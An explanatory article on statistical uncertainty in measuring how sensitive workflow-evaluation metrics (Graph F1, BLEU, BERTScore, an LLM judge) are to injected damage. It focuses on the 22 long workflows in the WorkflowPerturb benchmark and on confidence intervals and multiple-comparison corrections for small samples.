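# How reliable are estimates of a metric's sensitivity when examples are few, as with long workflows?

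## What is a metric's sensitivity, and why check it by length?

An evaluation metric is any procedure that scores an output of a computer system. Some metrics count the words that an output shares with a reference text. Others use a large language model to grade the output against a rubric, an approach called "LLM-as-a-judge". Engineers use the score to notice when a system has got worse, which works only if the score changes when quality drops. This property is usually called sensitivity. Engineers measure it by running the metric on a corpus, a collection of test examples, which may well contain thousands of short examples and a couple of dozen long ones.

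A workflow is a graph in which each node is a step described in plain language and each arrow means that one step must come before another. Language models now write many workflows. *WORKFLOWPERTURB* (Kanda, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a production system that turns a written troubleshooting guide into a workflow for handling outages. An engineer reviews each workflow, and the approved version becomes the golden workflow, the reference for judging later versions. When the team switches to a newer model or rewrites a prompt, the system produces a new candidate from the same guide. The candidate is often quite different, and somebody has to decide whether it is still safe to run. Manual review doesn't scale, so a metric compares the candidate with the golden workflow and returns a score, typically between 0 and 1.

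That score is hard to interpret. Kanda and colleagues ask whether a drop from 0.90 to 0.84 means harmless rephrasing or the loss of an essential dependency, and their data show that it can be hard to tell. One of their metrics, Graph F1, is based on the largest set of steps and connections the two workflows share. Workflows that had lost roughly a tenth of their steps averaged 0.90 on it, while workflows with nothing removed but half of their step descriptions paraphrased by a model averaged 0.85. The harmless change lowered the score more than the harmful one because Graph F1 matches steps by the similarity of their descriptions, so a heavily reworded step can go unmatched.

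### Two meanings of sensitivity

To learn how a metric responds to damage, we need to know how large the damage is. A perturbation is a deliberate, known change to a golden workflow, and its severity is the share of steps that the change affects. *BabelJudge* (2026) applies the same idea to reference trajectories, which are step-by-step records of what an AI agent did. It degrades them, for instance by cutting them off at the midpoint, so that the better version is always known.

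Severity here is a count, not a measure of risk, since one lost step can ruin a workflow while another goes unnoticed. One variant that Kanda and colleagues inspected by hand kept the instruction to print a shipping label but dropped the step of sending the parcel.

The table shows how Graph F1 changes when one, two or three steps are deleted from a six-step workflow for producing a blog post, which Kanda and colleagues use as an illustration. Graph F1 is the harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R), of precision (P), the share of the candidate's steps that match, and recall (R), the share of the golden workflow's steps that match. The scores are a worked calculation, not published data. The calculation assumes that the workflow is a simple chain, that the deleted steps come off the end, and that everything left matches perfectly, so precision is always 1.

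| Steps deleted | Severity | Recall | Score | Alarm if score is below 0.75 | Alarm if score is below 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | no | no |
| 1 | 17% | 0.83 | 0.91 | no | no |
| 2 | 33% | 0.67 | 0.80 | no | yes |
| 3 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.67 | yes | yes |

Sensitivity can mean how steeply a metric's score falls as outputs get worse. The sensitivity slope measures this as the drop in mean score per unit of added severity. Between one deletion and three, the score falls by 0.24 while severity rises by about 33 percentage points, which gives a slope of 0.73. At that slope, ten extra percentage points of severity lower the score by about 0.07. *AutoMetrics* (2025) uses the word in a similar sense, for whether a metric gives lower scores to degraded outputs.

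The other meaning of sensitivity comes from medicine. Altman and Bland (1994), in *Diagnostic tests 1*, define a test's sensitivity as the proportion of people with a condition whom the test correctly identifies. In their example, a liver scan identified 231 of 258 patients with abnormal livers, or 90%. For a workflow metric, the equivalent is the detection rate, the share of truly degraded items that the metric flags at a given threshold. The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable items that it flags at the same threshold. The liver scan gave a correct normal result for 54 of 86 healthy patients (a specificity of 63%), so its false-alarm rate was 37%.

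The slope does not determine the detection rate. In the table the slope is 0.73 whatever the threshold, yet an alarm set at 0.75 misses the loss of two steps out of six and an alarm set at 0.85 catches it. A metric with a very shallow slope could still detect nearly everything if its scores scattered little and the threshold were well placed. The detection rate depends on how individual scores fall around the threshold and on where one draws the line between "degraded" and "acceptable", while the slope depends only on mean scores.

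Real scores vary even among workflows with the same share of steps deleted. Kanda and colleagues recommend an alarm for missing steps when the score falls below 0.75, which is close to the mean score of workflows with 30% of their steps deleted. The alarm fires on 58.4% of those workflows and on 99.7% of those with half their steps deleted. It also fires on 21.5% of workflows with half their descriptions paraphrased and nothing removed. Raising the threshold would catch more deletions but also flag more paraphrases.

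A detection rate can be worthless without the false-alarm rate, as Mohammadi (2026) shows in *trajectory-judge*. He injected faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk and asked a language model with 14 billion parameters to spot them, showing it only the customer's request and the final reply. For four kinds of fault, the reply was identical to that of the correct run, so the model had no evidence of the fault. It still flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the kind of fault, but it flagged the original correct runs at the same rates. Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting the flag rate on the original runs from the flag rate on their faulty copies, which gives zero here. When he told the same model to check every step, it caught all the faults of these four kinds and flagged none of 100 correct runs.

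### What an average hides

All the figures so far pool workflows of every length. A stratum is a part of the corpus that shares some property, such as having 16 or more steps, and a thin stratum has few examples. There are decent reasons to suspect that sensitivity differs between length strata.

Judging from its wording, the rubric that Kanda and colleagues gave their language-model judge could flatten the slope for long workflows, even if the judge is just as competent at scoring them. A workflow gets 4 points out of 5 when only one minor step is missing and 2 points when it omits several key steps. These scores depend on the number of missing steps, whereas severity is the share of steps removed. At the mildest severity, a six-step workflow loses one step and a 30-step workflow loses three. The long workflow may therefore already be close to missing "several" steps, which would leave its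 score less room to fall as severity increases.

Language-model judges may also respond to length itself. *BabelJudge* tests whether judges prefer the longer of two trajectories even when the extra steps add nothing. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a judge's error rates can depend on the trajectories it reads, so rates measured on one agent cannot in general be assumed to hold for another. The paper's preregistered test of trajectory length has not yet been run. The case for checking sensitivity by length therefore rests more on plausible mechanisms than on a measured effect.

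The overall figure will not do the checking. If a stratum makes up a share *w* of the corpus, then

overall detection rate = (1 − *w*) × (rate elsewhere) + *w* × (rate in the stratum).

In the corpus of Kanda and colleagues, 22 of 4,973 golden workflows have 16 steps or more, so *w* is 0.44%. Suppose that each workflow contributes one degraded variant and that a metric detects 90% of them at every length. If it instead detected none of the variants from long workflows, its overall detection rate would fall only from 90.0% to 89.6%. Even if a metric detected every variant, losing all the long ones would lower its rate by only 0.44 percentage points. Similarly, an overall slope of 0.72 would become 0.717 if long workflows contributed a slope of zero, which still rounds to 0.72.

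Oakden-Rayner and colleagues described this problem in medical imaging in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019). They gave the name "hidden stratification" to cases where a dataset contains unrecognised subsets on which a model does much worse, and they found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem in language models and adds that standard leaderboards rarely break their results down by group. Length is an easy way to group examples, because it only requires counting the steps.

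### Precision, bias and representativeness

Breaking the results down by length leaves only 22 workflows in the long stratum, and a different 22 would have given a different figure. The standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies by chance from one sample of that size to the next. For a mean, the textbook calculation divides the standard deviation of the individual results by the square root of their number, as NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* describes.

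A 95% confidence interval is a range computed from the sample. By the usual rule of thumb, it extends about twice the standard error to either side of the estimate. If many people drew samples and computed ranges this way, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true value. This percentage is called the coverage. An interval is useful even when the observed result looks perfect. Mohammadi saw no false alarms in 100 correct runs, but the 95% interval for the false alarm rate still extends to 3.6%.

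The standard deviation describes how widely individual values spread, while the standard error, which people often confuse with it, describes how precisely one knows their mean (Habibzadeh, 2025, *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean*). Kanda and colleagues report a mean Graph F1 of 0.76 ± 0.06 for 30% deletions, where 0.06 is the standard deviation. If the workflows are independent, the standard error of that mean over the whole corpus is below 0.001. For 22 workflows with the same spread, it would be about 0.013, fifteen times as large.

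With 4,973 independent variants and a detection rate of 90%, the standard error of the overall rate is about 0.43 percentage points. Missing every variant from the long workflows lowered that rate by 0.40 points, so a reader who had only the overall rate could not tell this failure from chance.

A small sample can still be enough, though, when the effect is large. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises teams to begin with 20 to 50 simple tasks because early changes to a system tend to have large effects, which small samples can show. Similarly, if half the steps were removed from each of 22 long workflows and a metric missed the change every time, that would be enough to distrust the metric. Small samples are a problem for finer questions, such as whether the detection rate is 70% or 90%.

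An estimate can also be precise but biased, meaning that it errs in the same direction however many examples one collects. A small bias arises in the six-step workflow because Kanda and colleagues round up to whole steps, labeling the deletion of one step out of six as 10% severity when the true share is 17%. Computing the slope from the labels 10% and 50% gives 0.61 instead of the table's 0.73. A 20-step workflow avoids this error because 10% of it is exactly two steps. Anyone who compared the two lengths by label would therefore attribute to length a difference caused by rounding, and collecting more six-step workflows would make the mistaken figure more precise without correcting it.

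The 22 workflows can be used to estimate how well a metric detects damage in those workflows alone or in long workflows generally. NIST makes a similar distinction for benchmarks, separating a system's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The second estimate has a wider interval because it must allow for chance in which questions were included. But the wider interval only covers a population that the sample resembles. Twenty-two long household chores could give a sound estimate for long household chores but very little information about a 30-step response to a data-centre outage, with its branches and calls to software tools.

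Evaluators call this concern external validity, meaning whether results under test conditions generalise to real ones. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. Such a sample is hard to get for long workflows, because a random sample of 100 from the corpus above would contain, on average, fewer than one workflow of 16 steps or more.

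## What did a benchmark with 22 long workflows find?

Kanda and colleagues at Microsoft and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign built WorkflowPerturb to test how seven common metrics respond to damage of known size. Long workflows were not their main interest, but the latest version of the paper splits the results by workflow size, so it shows both a sensitivity estimate for long workflows and the number of examples behind it.

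### The corpus and its damaged copies

The golden workflows come from WorFBench, a benchmark for language models that write workflows. Qiao and colleagues introduced it in *Benchmarking Agentic Workflow Generation* (2024). According to *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?* (2025), which uses WorFBench to test compressed models, the benchmark has about 18,000 training samples and nearly 3,000 test and held-out samples. The samples cover function calls, problem solving, physical tasks and open-ended planning.

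Kanda and colleagues kept only workflows with at least five steps, because shorter ones have too little to damage. That gave them 4,973 golden workflows with 5 to 41 steps and a median of six. Of these, 3,842 have five to seven steps, 1,109 have 8 to 15, and 22 have 16 or more. Among those 22, nine have 16 to 20 steps and 13 have 21 to 41. The filter sets no upper limit, so the shortage of long workflows comes from the source corpus.

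The team chose three perturbations that resemble faults they had noticed in workflows written by language models:

- **Missing steps** deletes randomly chosen steps.
- **Compressed steps** merges steps, so that "locate the mug" and "pick up the mug" become one. The team counts this as damage because each step should correspond to one use of a tool, and merging blurs that.
- **Description changes** rewords steps while keeping their meaning and order. This is the harmless case, and a good metric should ignore it.

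Each of the three perturbations comes at 10%, 30% and 50% severity, so every golden workflow has nine variants. The corpus has 44,757 variants, of which 198 come from the 22 long workflows.

The design also sets a target score for each type of edit. After a deletion or compression, the target is one minus the severity, so a workflow that has lost 30% of its steps should score 0.7. After a paraphrase, the target is always 1. An ideal metric would therefore have a slope of 1 for deletion and compression and 0 for paraphrase.

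GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, wrote most of the variants. Its prompt contained the golden workflow, a solved example and the exact number of steps to change. The solved examples have four to seven steps, so they are much closer to the typical workflow in the corpus than to the long ones. A program then checked how many steps the model had changed. If the number was wrong, the program sent the variant back with an error message, up to three times, before a stronger model took over. The appendix appears to show that first attempts failed 18% of the time for missing steps, 28% for compressed steps and 45% for description changes.

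Counting steps cannot show whether a merged step still contains everything it should, so the team read 90 variants, ten for each combination of perturbation and severity. They found one fault, the unsent parcel mentioned earlier. All 90 came from workflows based on WikiHow, one of seven source datasets, so the check provides little evidence about the other six. A later recount of the whole dataset found 175 variants with mismatched step counts, 100 of them in the missing-steps group. The team kept and marked these variants after finding that removing them would change each metric's mean score by at most 0.0022 at any severity.

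### Seven metrics

Two of the metrics, Graph F1 and Chain F1, come from WorFBench's scoring method. Chain F1 works like Graph F1 but counts the longest series of matched steps that appear in the right order. For both metrics, Kanda and colleagues count two steps as matching if their descriptions have a similarity of at least 0.8. They did not vary this cut-off.

BLEU and GLEU, developed for translation and similar tasks, count the words and short phrases that a candidate text shares with a reference. BLEU measures how much of the candidate's wording appears in the reference and penalizes short candidates. GLEU also considers how much of the reference's wording appears in the candidate.

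BERTScore compares the meaning of step descriptions using embeddings, which are numerical representations of text computed by a language model. The team cuts the longer list of steps to the length of the shorter one, then pairs the steps by position. The score therefore stays perfect if only the last step is missing, but every pair is mismatched if the first step is missing. This probably explains much of the variation in BERTScore when steps are missing, where its standard deviation is 0.26 to 0.30, compared with 0.06 for Graph F1.

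Kendall's tau measures order by subtracting the share of matched-step pairs in the wrong order from the share in the right order. Deleting steps doesn't reorder the rest, so the score should stay at 1 under the published formula, but the reported mean falls from 0.81 at 10% severity to 0.44 at 50%. Failed matches are an unlikely cause, since paraphrased workflows average at least 0.99. The code presumably also penalizes missing steps in a way the formula omits.

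The seventh metric is a language-model judge. GPT-4o reads both workflows and grades the candidate from 0 to 5 using the rubric discussed earlier. The team averages the grades from three calls and rescales the result to between 0 and 1.

### One slope for three severities

The study's sensitivity figure is the average of two slopes. One runs from 10% to 30% severity and the other from 30% to 50%. Writing *s*(10), *s*(30) and *s*(50) for a metric's mean scores at the three severities, the two slopes are

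[*s*(10) − *s*(30)] / 0.20 and [*s*(30) − *s*(50)] / 0.20.

When we average them, *s*(30) cancels out, leaving

slope = 2.5 × [*s*(10) − *s*(50)].

For missing steps, Graph F1 averages 0.90 at 10% severity and 0.61 at 50%, with a slope of 0.72. BLEU falls faster, with a slope of 1.23, but it also has a slope of 0.88 for harmless rewording, so a low BLEU score could easily mean that somebody has rephrased the workflow rather than left out steps. The judge has a slope of 0.80 for missing steps and −0.03 for rewording, both close to ideal.

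Because the middle score cancels, the summary is the same whether a metric declines steadily or drops early and then levels off. The judge's scores roughly follow the second pattern and hardly separate moderate damage from severe. For missing steps, its mean scores are 0.64 for mild damage, 0.36 for moderate and 0.32 for severe, so its slope is 1.38 over the first interval and only 0.21 over the second.

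The slope also leaves out any change in score below 10% severity. A perfect match earns 5 out of 5, or 1.0 after rescaling, so the judge has already deducted 0.36 at the mildest severity, more than it deducts over the entire range the slope covers. A judge could therefore have a shallow slope because it deducts little for missing steps, or because it deducts so much for the first few that it has little left to deduct.

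For missing steps, BERTScore's mean falls from 0.81 to 0.68 and then rises to 0.72. The slopes over the two intervals are 0.67 and −0.20, which average to 0.24, and Kanda and colleagues class that as low sensitivity. But the average is far from both slopes, and over the first interval BERTScore falls almost as fast as Graph F1, whose slope there is 0.71.

### The split by size

Kanda and colleagues recomputed the slope for each metric and perturbation within three strata. The table shows a stable result and the three divergences they single out.

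| Metric and perturbation | 5–7 steps (3,842 workflows) | 8–15 steps (1,109 workflows) | 16 or more steps (22 workflows) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph F1, missing steps | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Judge, missing steps | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| Kendall's tau, compressed steps | 1.45 | 1.32 | 0.95 |
| BERTScore, compressed steps | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.68 |

Kanda and colleagues call the slopes "broadly stable" between the two larger strata. In the long stratum, Graph F1's slope still hardly changes, but the judge's slope drops by more than half. Raising the severity from 10% to 50% lowers the judge's mean score by 1.7 points out of 5 for workflows of 8 to 15 steps, and by about 0.6 points for the long ones. On the paper's scale, where 0.8 and above is high and under 0.3 is low, the judge's slope falls from high to barely moderate.

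If the change were real, it would matter in practice, because two of the three divergences affect metrics that the paper recommends for those faults. For each kind of fault, the paper recommends a main metric and a supporting one. The judge is the supporting metric for missing steps. Kendall's tau is the main metric for compressed steps, and its slope for them falls from 1.32 to 0.95.

In the full results for compressed steps, six of the seven metrics have a shallower slope in the long stratum than in the middle one, by between 18% and 30%, and only BERTScore has a steeper one. These six results aren't independent evidence that long workflows are different, because all the metrics scored the same variants of the same 22 workflows. If those variants happened to be unusual, most of the metrics would shift together. Chain F1 and Graph F1 also show how uncertain the long-stratum estimates are.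 For missing steps, their slopes agree to two decimal places in both larger strata, but in the long stratum they are 0.78 and 0.69.

Kanda and colleagues draw no conclusion about long workflows from these results. They print the long column "for completeness", describe the divergences as "within the noise such a sample admits", and treat long industrial workflows as "untested rather than validated". The claim about noise depends on how much individual long workflows differ from one another, and readers cannot check it from the slopes alone because the table has no standard errors or confidence intervals.

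The team has reasons for caution besides having only 22 long workflows. It scored workflows as written plans and never ran them, so nobody knows which drops in score correspond to a failed task. The corpus is entirely in English, the judge is a single model, and the perturbations do not include added, duplicated or reordered steps. These gaps affect workflows of every length, and a larger sample of the same kind would not close them.

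### What the alarms catch

The paper also defines score-based alarms, called gates, for teams to use when they update a model or a prompt. The main gate for missing steps is the 0.75 alarm described earlier, applied to Graph F1 or Chain F1. The gate for compressed steps fires when Kendall's tau is below 0.65, and the gate for description changes fires when BLEU or GLEU is below 0.70. Kanda and colleagues chose these thresholds from mean scores, aiming to pass workflows with about 10% damage and trigger a review of those with about 30%.

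Individual workflows do not follow the means as closely. At 30% severity, the missing-steps gate detects 58.4% of the cases it should catch and misses the other 41.6%. The compressed-steps gate does better at that severity, flagging 89.7% of variants, but it also flags 21.0% of variants with 10% severity, which it was supposed to let through. Kanda and colleagues blame the habit of reading a mean as a guarantee about individual cases more than they blame the metrics. They advise each team to adjust the thresholds to its tolerance for missed faults and false alarms.

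The paper breaks down slopes by workflow size but gives these firing rates only for the whole corpus. There is therefore no published detection rate for the 22 long workflows or the 1,109 in the middle stratum. An engineer who wants to know how often the missing-steps gate would catch a damaged 20-step workflow has only the pooled rate of 58.4%.

A calculation suggests that the pooled rate could be badly wrong for long workflows. The calculation is not in the paper. Like the six-step example earlier, it assumes that everything left matches perfectly, so the score depends only on recall, *R*:

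F1 = 2*R* / (1 + *R*).

This falls below 0.75 only if *R* is below 0.6, which means more than 40% of the steps are missing. A nominal 30% deletion can remove more than 40% of the steps in a short workflow, because the number of deleted steps is rounded up.

| Steps in golden workflow | Steps deleted at nominal 30% | True share deleted | F1 | Below 0.75? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 40% | 0.75 | exactly on the threshold |
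| 6 | 2 | 33% | 0.80 | no |
| 7 | 3 | 43% | 0.73 | yes |
| 8 | 3 | 38% | 0.77 | no |
| 20 | 6 | 30% | 0.82 | no |

Under these assumptions, the gate would never fire on a 30% deletion from a workflow with eight or more steps. The true rate is probably above zero, because some surviving steps will fail to match and lower the score. But the assumptions seem fairly realistic for this metric, since they give a slope of 0.70 for a 20-step workflow and the measured slope in the long stratum is 0.69. If they are roughly right, most of the 58.4% comes from workflows with five or seven steps, and the gate could miss nearly every 30% deletion from a long workflow, even though Graph F1 has almost the same slope at every length.

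## How uncertain is an estimate from about twenty examples?

Kanda and colleagues claim that the divergences among the 22 long workflows are within the noise. The standard deviations they publish for the whole corpus allow a rough check of this claim. The judge's slope for missing steps was 0.32 on long workflows and 0.85 on workflows of 8 to 15 steps, and the check suggests that noise doesn't explain this difference very well.

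### The standard error of a slope

The slope is 2.5 times the gap between the mean score at 10% severity and the mean score at 50%. Every golden workflow has a variant at both severities, so one can also subtract within each workflow first and average afterwards. Write *D* for a workflow's score at 10% minus its score at 50%. Then

slope = 2.5 × mean of *D*

standard error = 2.5 × (standard deviation of *D*) / √*n*

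Here *n* is the number of golden workflows, not the number of variants. The long workflows give only 22 values of *D* for one metric and one perturbation.

Subtracting within a workflow removes anything that shifts both of its scores by the same amount, such as wording that a metric finds hard to match. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, make the same point about comparing two models on the same questions. How much the subtraction helps depends on the correlation *ρ* between the two scores:

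variance of *D* = *σ*₁₀² + *σ*₅₀² − 2*ρσ*₁₀*σ*₅₀

where *σ*₁₀ and *σ*₅₀ are the standard deviations of the scores at the two severities. If workflows that score high at 10% also tend to score high at 50%, *ρ* is positive and the slope is more precise.

For large samples, the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the slope. Small samples need a larger multiple, because the standard deviation of *D* is itself an estimate and may be too low. The multiple comes from Student's t distribution and is 2.045 for 30 examples and 2.08 for 22. This adjustment has a much smaller effect than dividing by √*n*, which makes the standard error for 22 workflows about seven times as large as for the 1,109 workflows in the middle stratum, if *D* varies equally in both groups.

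### Is the judge's shallow slope just noise?

None of the calculations in this part come from the paper. Kanda and colleagues do not report the standard deviation of *D* for any stratum, but they report how much scores vary at each severity across the corpus. For the judge and missing steps, the standard deviations are 0.21 at 10% severity and 0.10 at 50%. If scores for long workflows vary as much as the rest, and a workflow's scores at the two severities are uncorrelated, the standard deviation of *D* is √(0.21² + 0.10²) = 0.23 and the standard error of the slope is 2.5 × 0.23 / √22 = 0.12. The 95% interval for the slope is then 0.06 to 0.58.

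That interval is very wide. At the low end, the judge's score is almost the same whether a workflow loses a tenth of its steps or half of them. At the high end, its score changes nearly as much as Graph F1 does. Still, the whole interval lies below the judge's slopes of 0.78 and 0.85 in the two larger strata.

The gap between the long and middle strata is 0.53. The middle stratum is so large that its standard error is only about 0.02, which adds little to the standard error of the gap. That is about 0.125, so the gap is 4.2 standard errors. If length made no difference, chance would produce a gap of more than about two standard errors only one time in 20.

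The calculation depends on its assumptions, but the correlation between a workflow's scores at 10% and 50% doesn't matter much. A positive correlation would shrink the standard error and make the gap even harder to attribute to chance. The worst case is a correlation of −1, where every workflow that scores unusually high at 10% scores unusually low at 50%. That raises the standard deviation of *D* to 0.31, and the gap is still 3.2 standard errors.

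The assumption of equal variation matters more. The gap would shrink to about two standard errors if the standard deviation of *D* among long workflows were about 0.48, twice the figure for the corpus. Sampling error alone is unlikely to account for a difference that large, because if scores are roughly normal, a sample of 22 rarely gives a standard deviation more than 30% away from the true one. Scores for long workflows as a group would have to vary much more than those for the corpus.

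Only a strange pattern of scores would produce that much variation around such a small average drop. For example, a third of the long workflows could lose four points out of five between 10% and 50% severity, while the other two thirds gain a point. This would give a slope of 0.33 and a standard deviation of 0.47. But even if noise explained the small average drop, the judge would be unreliable for long workflows, because it would give most of them higher scores when more of their steps were missing.

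The calculation also treats the 22 workflows as unrelated. If several are near-copies of the same task, the real standard error is larger.

Actual scores would be better than any of these assumptions. Kanda and colleagues have released their dataset, and if it includes the judge's scores for the 22 long workflows, anyone could compute the standard deviation of *D* in a few minutes. If it doesn't, someone would have to run the judge again, which takes 132 calls to GPT-4o (three for each workflow at each of the two severities). At the paper's estimate of half a cent to one cent per call, that would cost about a dollar, if GPT-4o is still available.

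### The other gaps

The same calculation works for the other metrics, and the table uses the same assumptions throughout. It includes the divergences that Kanda and colleagues highlight, plus Graph F1, whose slope hardly changes with length, and Kendall's tau for harmless rewording, which the paper doesn't mark as divergent.

| Metric and perturbation | Slope, 16 or more steps (95% interval) | Slope, 8–15 steps | Gap in standard errors |
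|---|---|---|---|
| Graph F1, missing steps | 0.69 (0.60 to 0.78) | 0.70 | 0.2 |
| Judge, missing steps | 0.32 (0.06 to 0.58) | 0.85 | 4.2 |
| Kendall's tau, compressed steps | 0.95 (0.69 to 1.21) | 1.32 | 2.9 |
| BERTScore, compressed steps | 0.68 (0.29 to 1.07) | 0.31 | 1.9 |
| Kendall's tau, description changes | 0.27 (0.16 to 0.38) | 0.05 | 4.0 |

Twenty-two workflows are enough for some metrics. Graph F1 scores vary so little among workflows with the same damage that the interval for its slope is only about a third as wide as the judge's. That is narrow enough to tell fairly clearly whether Graph F1's slope on workflows like these is above 0.5, whereas the judge's interval ranges from almost no response to a decent one.

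BERTScore's slope more than doubles in the long stratum, but its scores vary so much that the difference is less than two standard errors. The paper's remark about noise seems right in this case.

The gap of 0.22 in Kendall's tau for description changes is the smallest of the four divergences, but it amounts to four standard errors because nearly every paraphrased workflow in the corpus has a tau close to 1, which makes the standard deviation tiny. The assumption of equal variation is also weakest here. If tau dropped by 0.8 in three of the 22 long workflows and didn't change in the other 19, the slope would be 0.27 and the standard deviation of *D* would be 0.28 rather than the 0.10 taken from the corpus. The gap would then be only 1.5 standard errors. Three unusual workflows could therefore easily produce this result, and a list of the 22 differences would show whether they do.

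### Twenty-one chances to find a gap

Seven metrics and three perturbations give 21 comparisons between the long and middle strata, and with that many, a large gap can easily appear by chance. If length had no effect on any metric and the comparisons were independent, each would have a 5% chance of showing a gap beyond the usual cut-off of about two standard errors. The chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.95²¹, or 66%.

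The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons. With 21 comparisons, the rate falls from 5% to 0.24%, and the cut-off rises from 2.08 standard errors to about 3.45. The judge's gap, at 4.2 standard errors, still exceeds the cut-off. With the correspondingly wider interval, the judge's slope is between 0.10 and 0.96 lower for long workflows than for the middle stratum. Kendall's tau for description changes also exceeds the cut-off, at 4.0, subject to the doubt about its variation. Tau for compressed steps, at 2.9, no longer does, and BERTScore was below even the original cut-off.

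The 21 comparisons aren't independent, since all seven metrics scored variants of the same workflows. The Bonferroni correction still limits false findings in that case, but it becomes stricter than necessary. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) compares it with several alternatives and recommends the Šidák correction for confidence intervals that must all hold at once when samples are under 100. In the simulations, its average coverage never fell below 95% for any type of data or sample size. With 21 comparisons, Šidák allows an error rate of 0.244% per comparison and Bonferroni allows 0.238%, so the choice makes practically no difference here.

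Holm's method gains a little power by relaxing the significance threshold step by step. It tests the most extreme gap at 5% / 21, the next at 5% / 20 and so on, and stops at the first gap that fails. In Arawjo's simulations, it produced at least one false finding about 2% to 3% of the time, below the permitted 5%. For the long workflows, it finds the same two gaps significant as Bonferroni does.

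How much correction is appropriate depends on the question. If a team had already chosen the judge for missing steps and asked, before seeing any results, whether it works on long workflows, it would be making one comparison and could use the ordinary cut-off. A reader who scans the table for surprises is making at least 21 comparisons. The surprises are also likely to be somewhat exaggerated, because the largest of many noisy gaps is usually partly due to chance.

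After the correction, the judge's divergence is hard to explain as noise unless long workflows vary far more than the corpus as a whole. Even if chance is ruled out, length may not be the cause, because the 22 workflows could also differ from shorter ones in their source or wording.

### Intervals for a detection rate

The uncertainty of a detection rate is easier to estimate in one respect, because each workflow is either flagged or missed, so the rate itself determines the variation. If an alarm flags a share *p* of *n* degraded workflows, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of *p*. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the mean of many independent observations is approximately normally distributed.

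Suppose the missing-steps gate flagged 13 of the 22 long workflows that had 30% of their steps deleted. That is 59%, as close to the pooled rate of 58.4% as a count out of 22 can get. The standard error is 10.5 percentage points, and the 95% interval from the normal approximation runs from 39% to 80%.

Now suppose that the gate flagged all 22 workflows. Then *p* is 1, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0, and the standard error is 0. The interval is the single point 100%, even though 22 detections can't prove that the gate never misses. This happens because the formula estimates variation from the observed rate, and there is no variation when every workflow is flagged. With 19, 20 or 21 detections, the upper end of the normal interval is above 100%, which is an impossible detection rate.

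Bowyer and colleagues discuss three better intervals:

- **Wilson interval.** This keeps every true rate *θ* for which the observed rate would be within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error computed from *θ* rather than from *p*. A true rate of 95%, for instance, does imply some variation, so the interval does not collapse.
- **Clopper-Pearson interval.** This uses exact binomial probabilities. It drops a true rate only if a count at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, would have a probability below 2.5%. Its coverage is at least 95% by construction, and usually more, which makes it wider than necessary.
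- **Beta posterior.** This Bayesian approach starts by treating all rates between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. After *k* detections in *n* workflows, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + *k*, 1 + *n* − *k*), and the interval is its middle 95%. Given the starting assumption, one can say that the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside, which is not what an ordinary confidence interval means.

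The Wilson interval has a closed form. With *z* = 1.96, it is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For 13 out of 22, the interval is centred on 0.577 and extends 0.190 to either side. The centre is slightly below the observed 0.591 because the formula pulls it toward one half.

| Method | 13 of 22 flagged | 22 of 22 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.39 to 0.80 | 1.00 to 1.00 |
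| Wilson | 0.39 to 0.77 | 0.85 to 1.00 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.36 to 0.79 | 0.85 to 1.00 |
| Beta posterior | 0.39 to 0.77 | 0.85 to 1.00 |

When the number of detections is not close to zero or to the total, the choice of method hardly matters, and all four intervals are about 40 percentage points wide. A result of 13 detections out of 22 is compatible with a gate that catches two in five damaged workflows and with one that catches three in four, whatever formula is used.

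For a perfect record, engineers usually care only about how low the true rate might be, which a one-sided bound gives. If the true rate is *θ*, the chance of flagging all 22 workflows is *θ*²². Setting this to 5% gives *θ* = 0.05^(1/22) = 0.87. So a perfect record on 22 long workflows supports a claim, with 95% confidence, that the gate catches at least 87% of such cases, but not that it catches at least 90%.

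Twenty-two workflows would be enough to test the prediction that the missing-steps gate hardly ever fires on a 30% deletion from a long workflow. If the true rate were the pooled 58.4%, the chance of seeing no alarms would be 0.416²², or about four in a billion. Even three alarms out of 22 would give a Wilson interval of 0.05 to 0.33, well below the pooled rate. The test requires no new workflows, because the 22 variants with 30% deletions already exist, and Graph F1 requires no paid model calls.

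### How often the intervals contain the truth

Simulations can test an interval's coverage because the person running them knows the true value. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 in all, and counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate.

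Even with 100 questions, the normal-approximation 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. With fewer questions, that percentage was even further from 95%. Only the Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to the intended level at every dataset size, while Clopper-Pearson intervals contained the true rate more often than intended. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for single rates.

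This test favours the Bayesian method somewhat, because the simulation drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated it with rates bunched around the middle or near one end. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide in small datasets, which is safer than being too narrow, and the problem faded quite quickly as the datasets grew.

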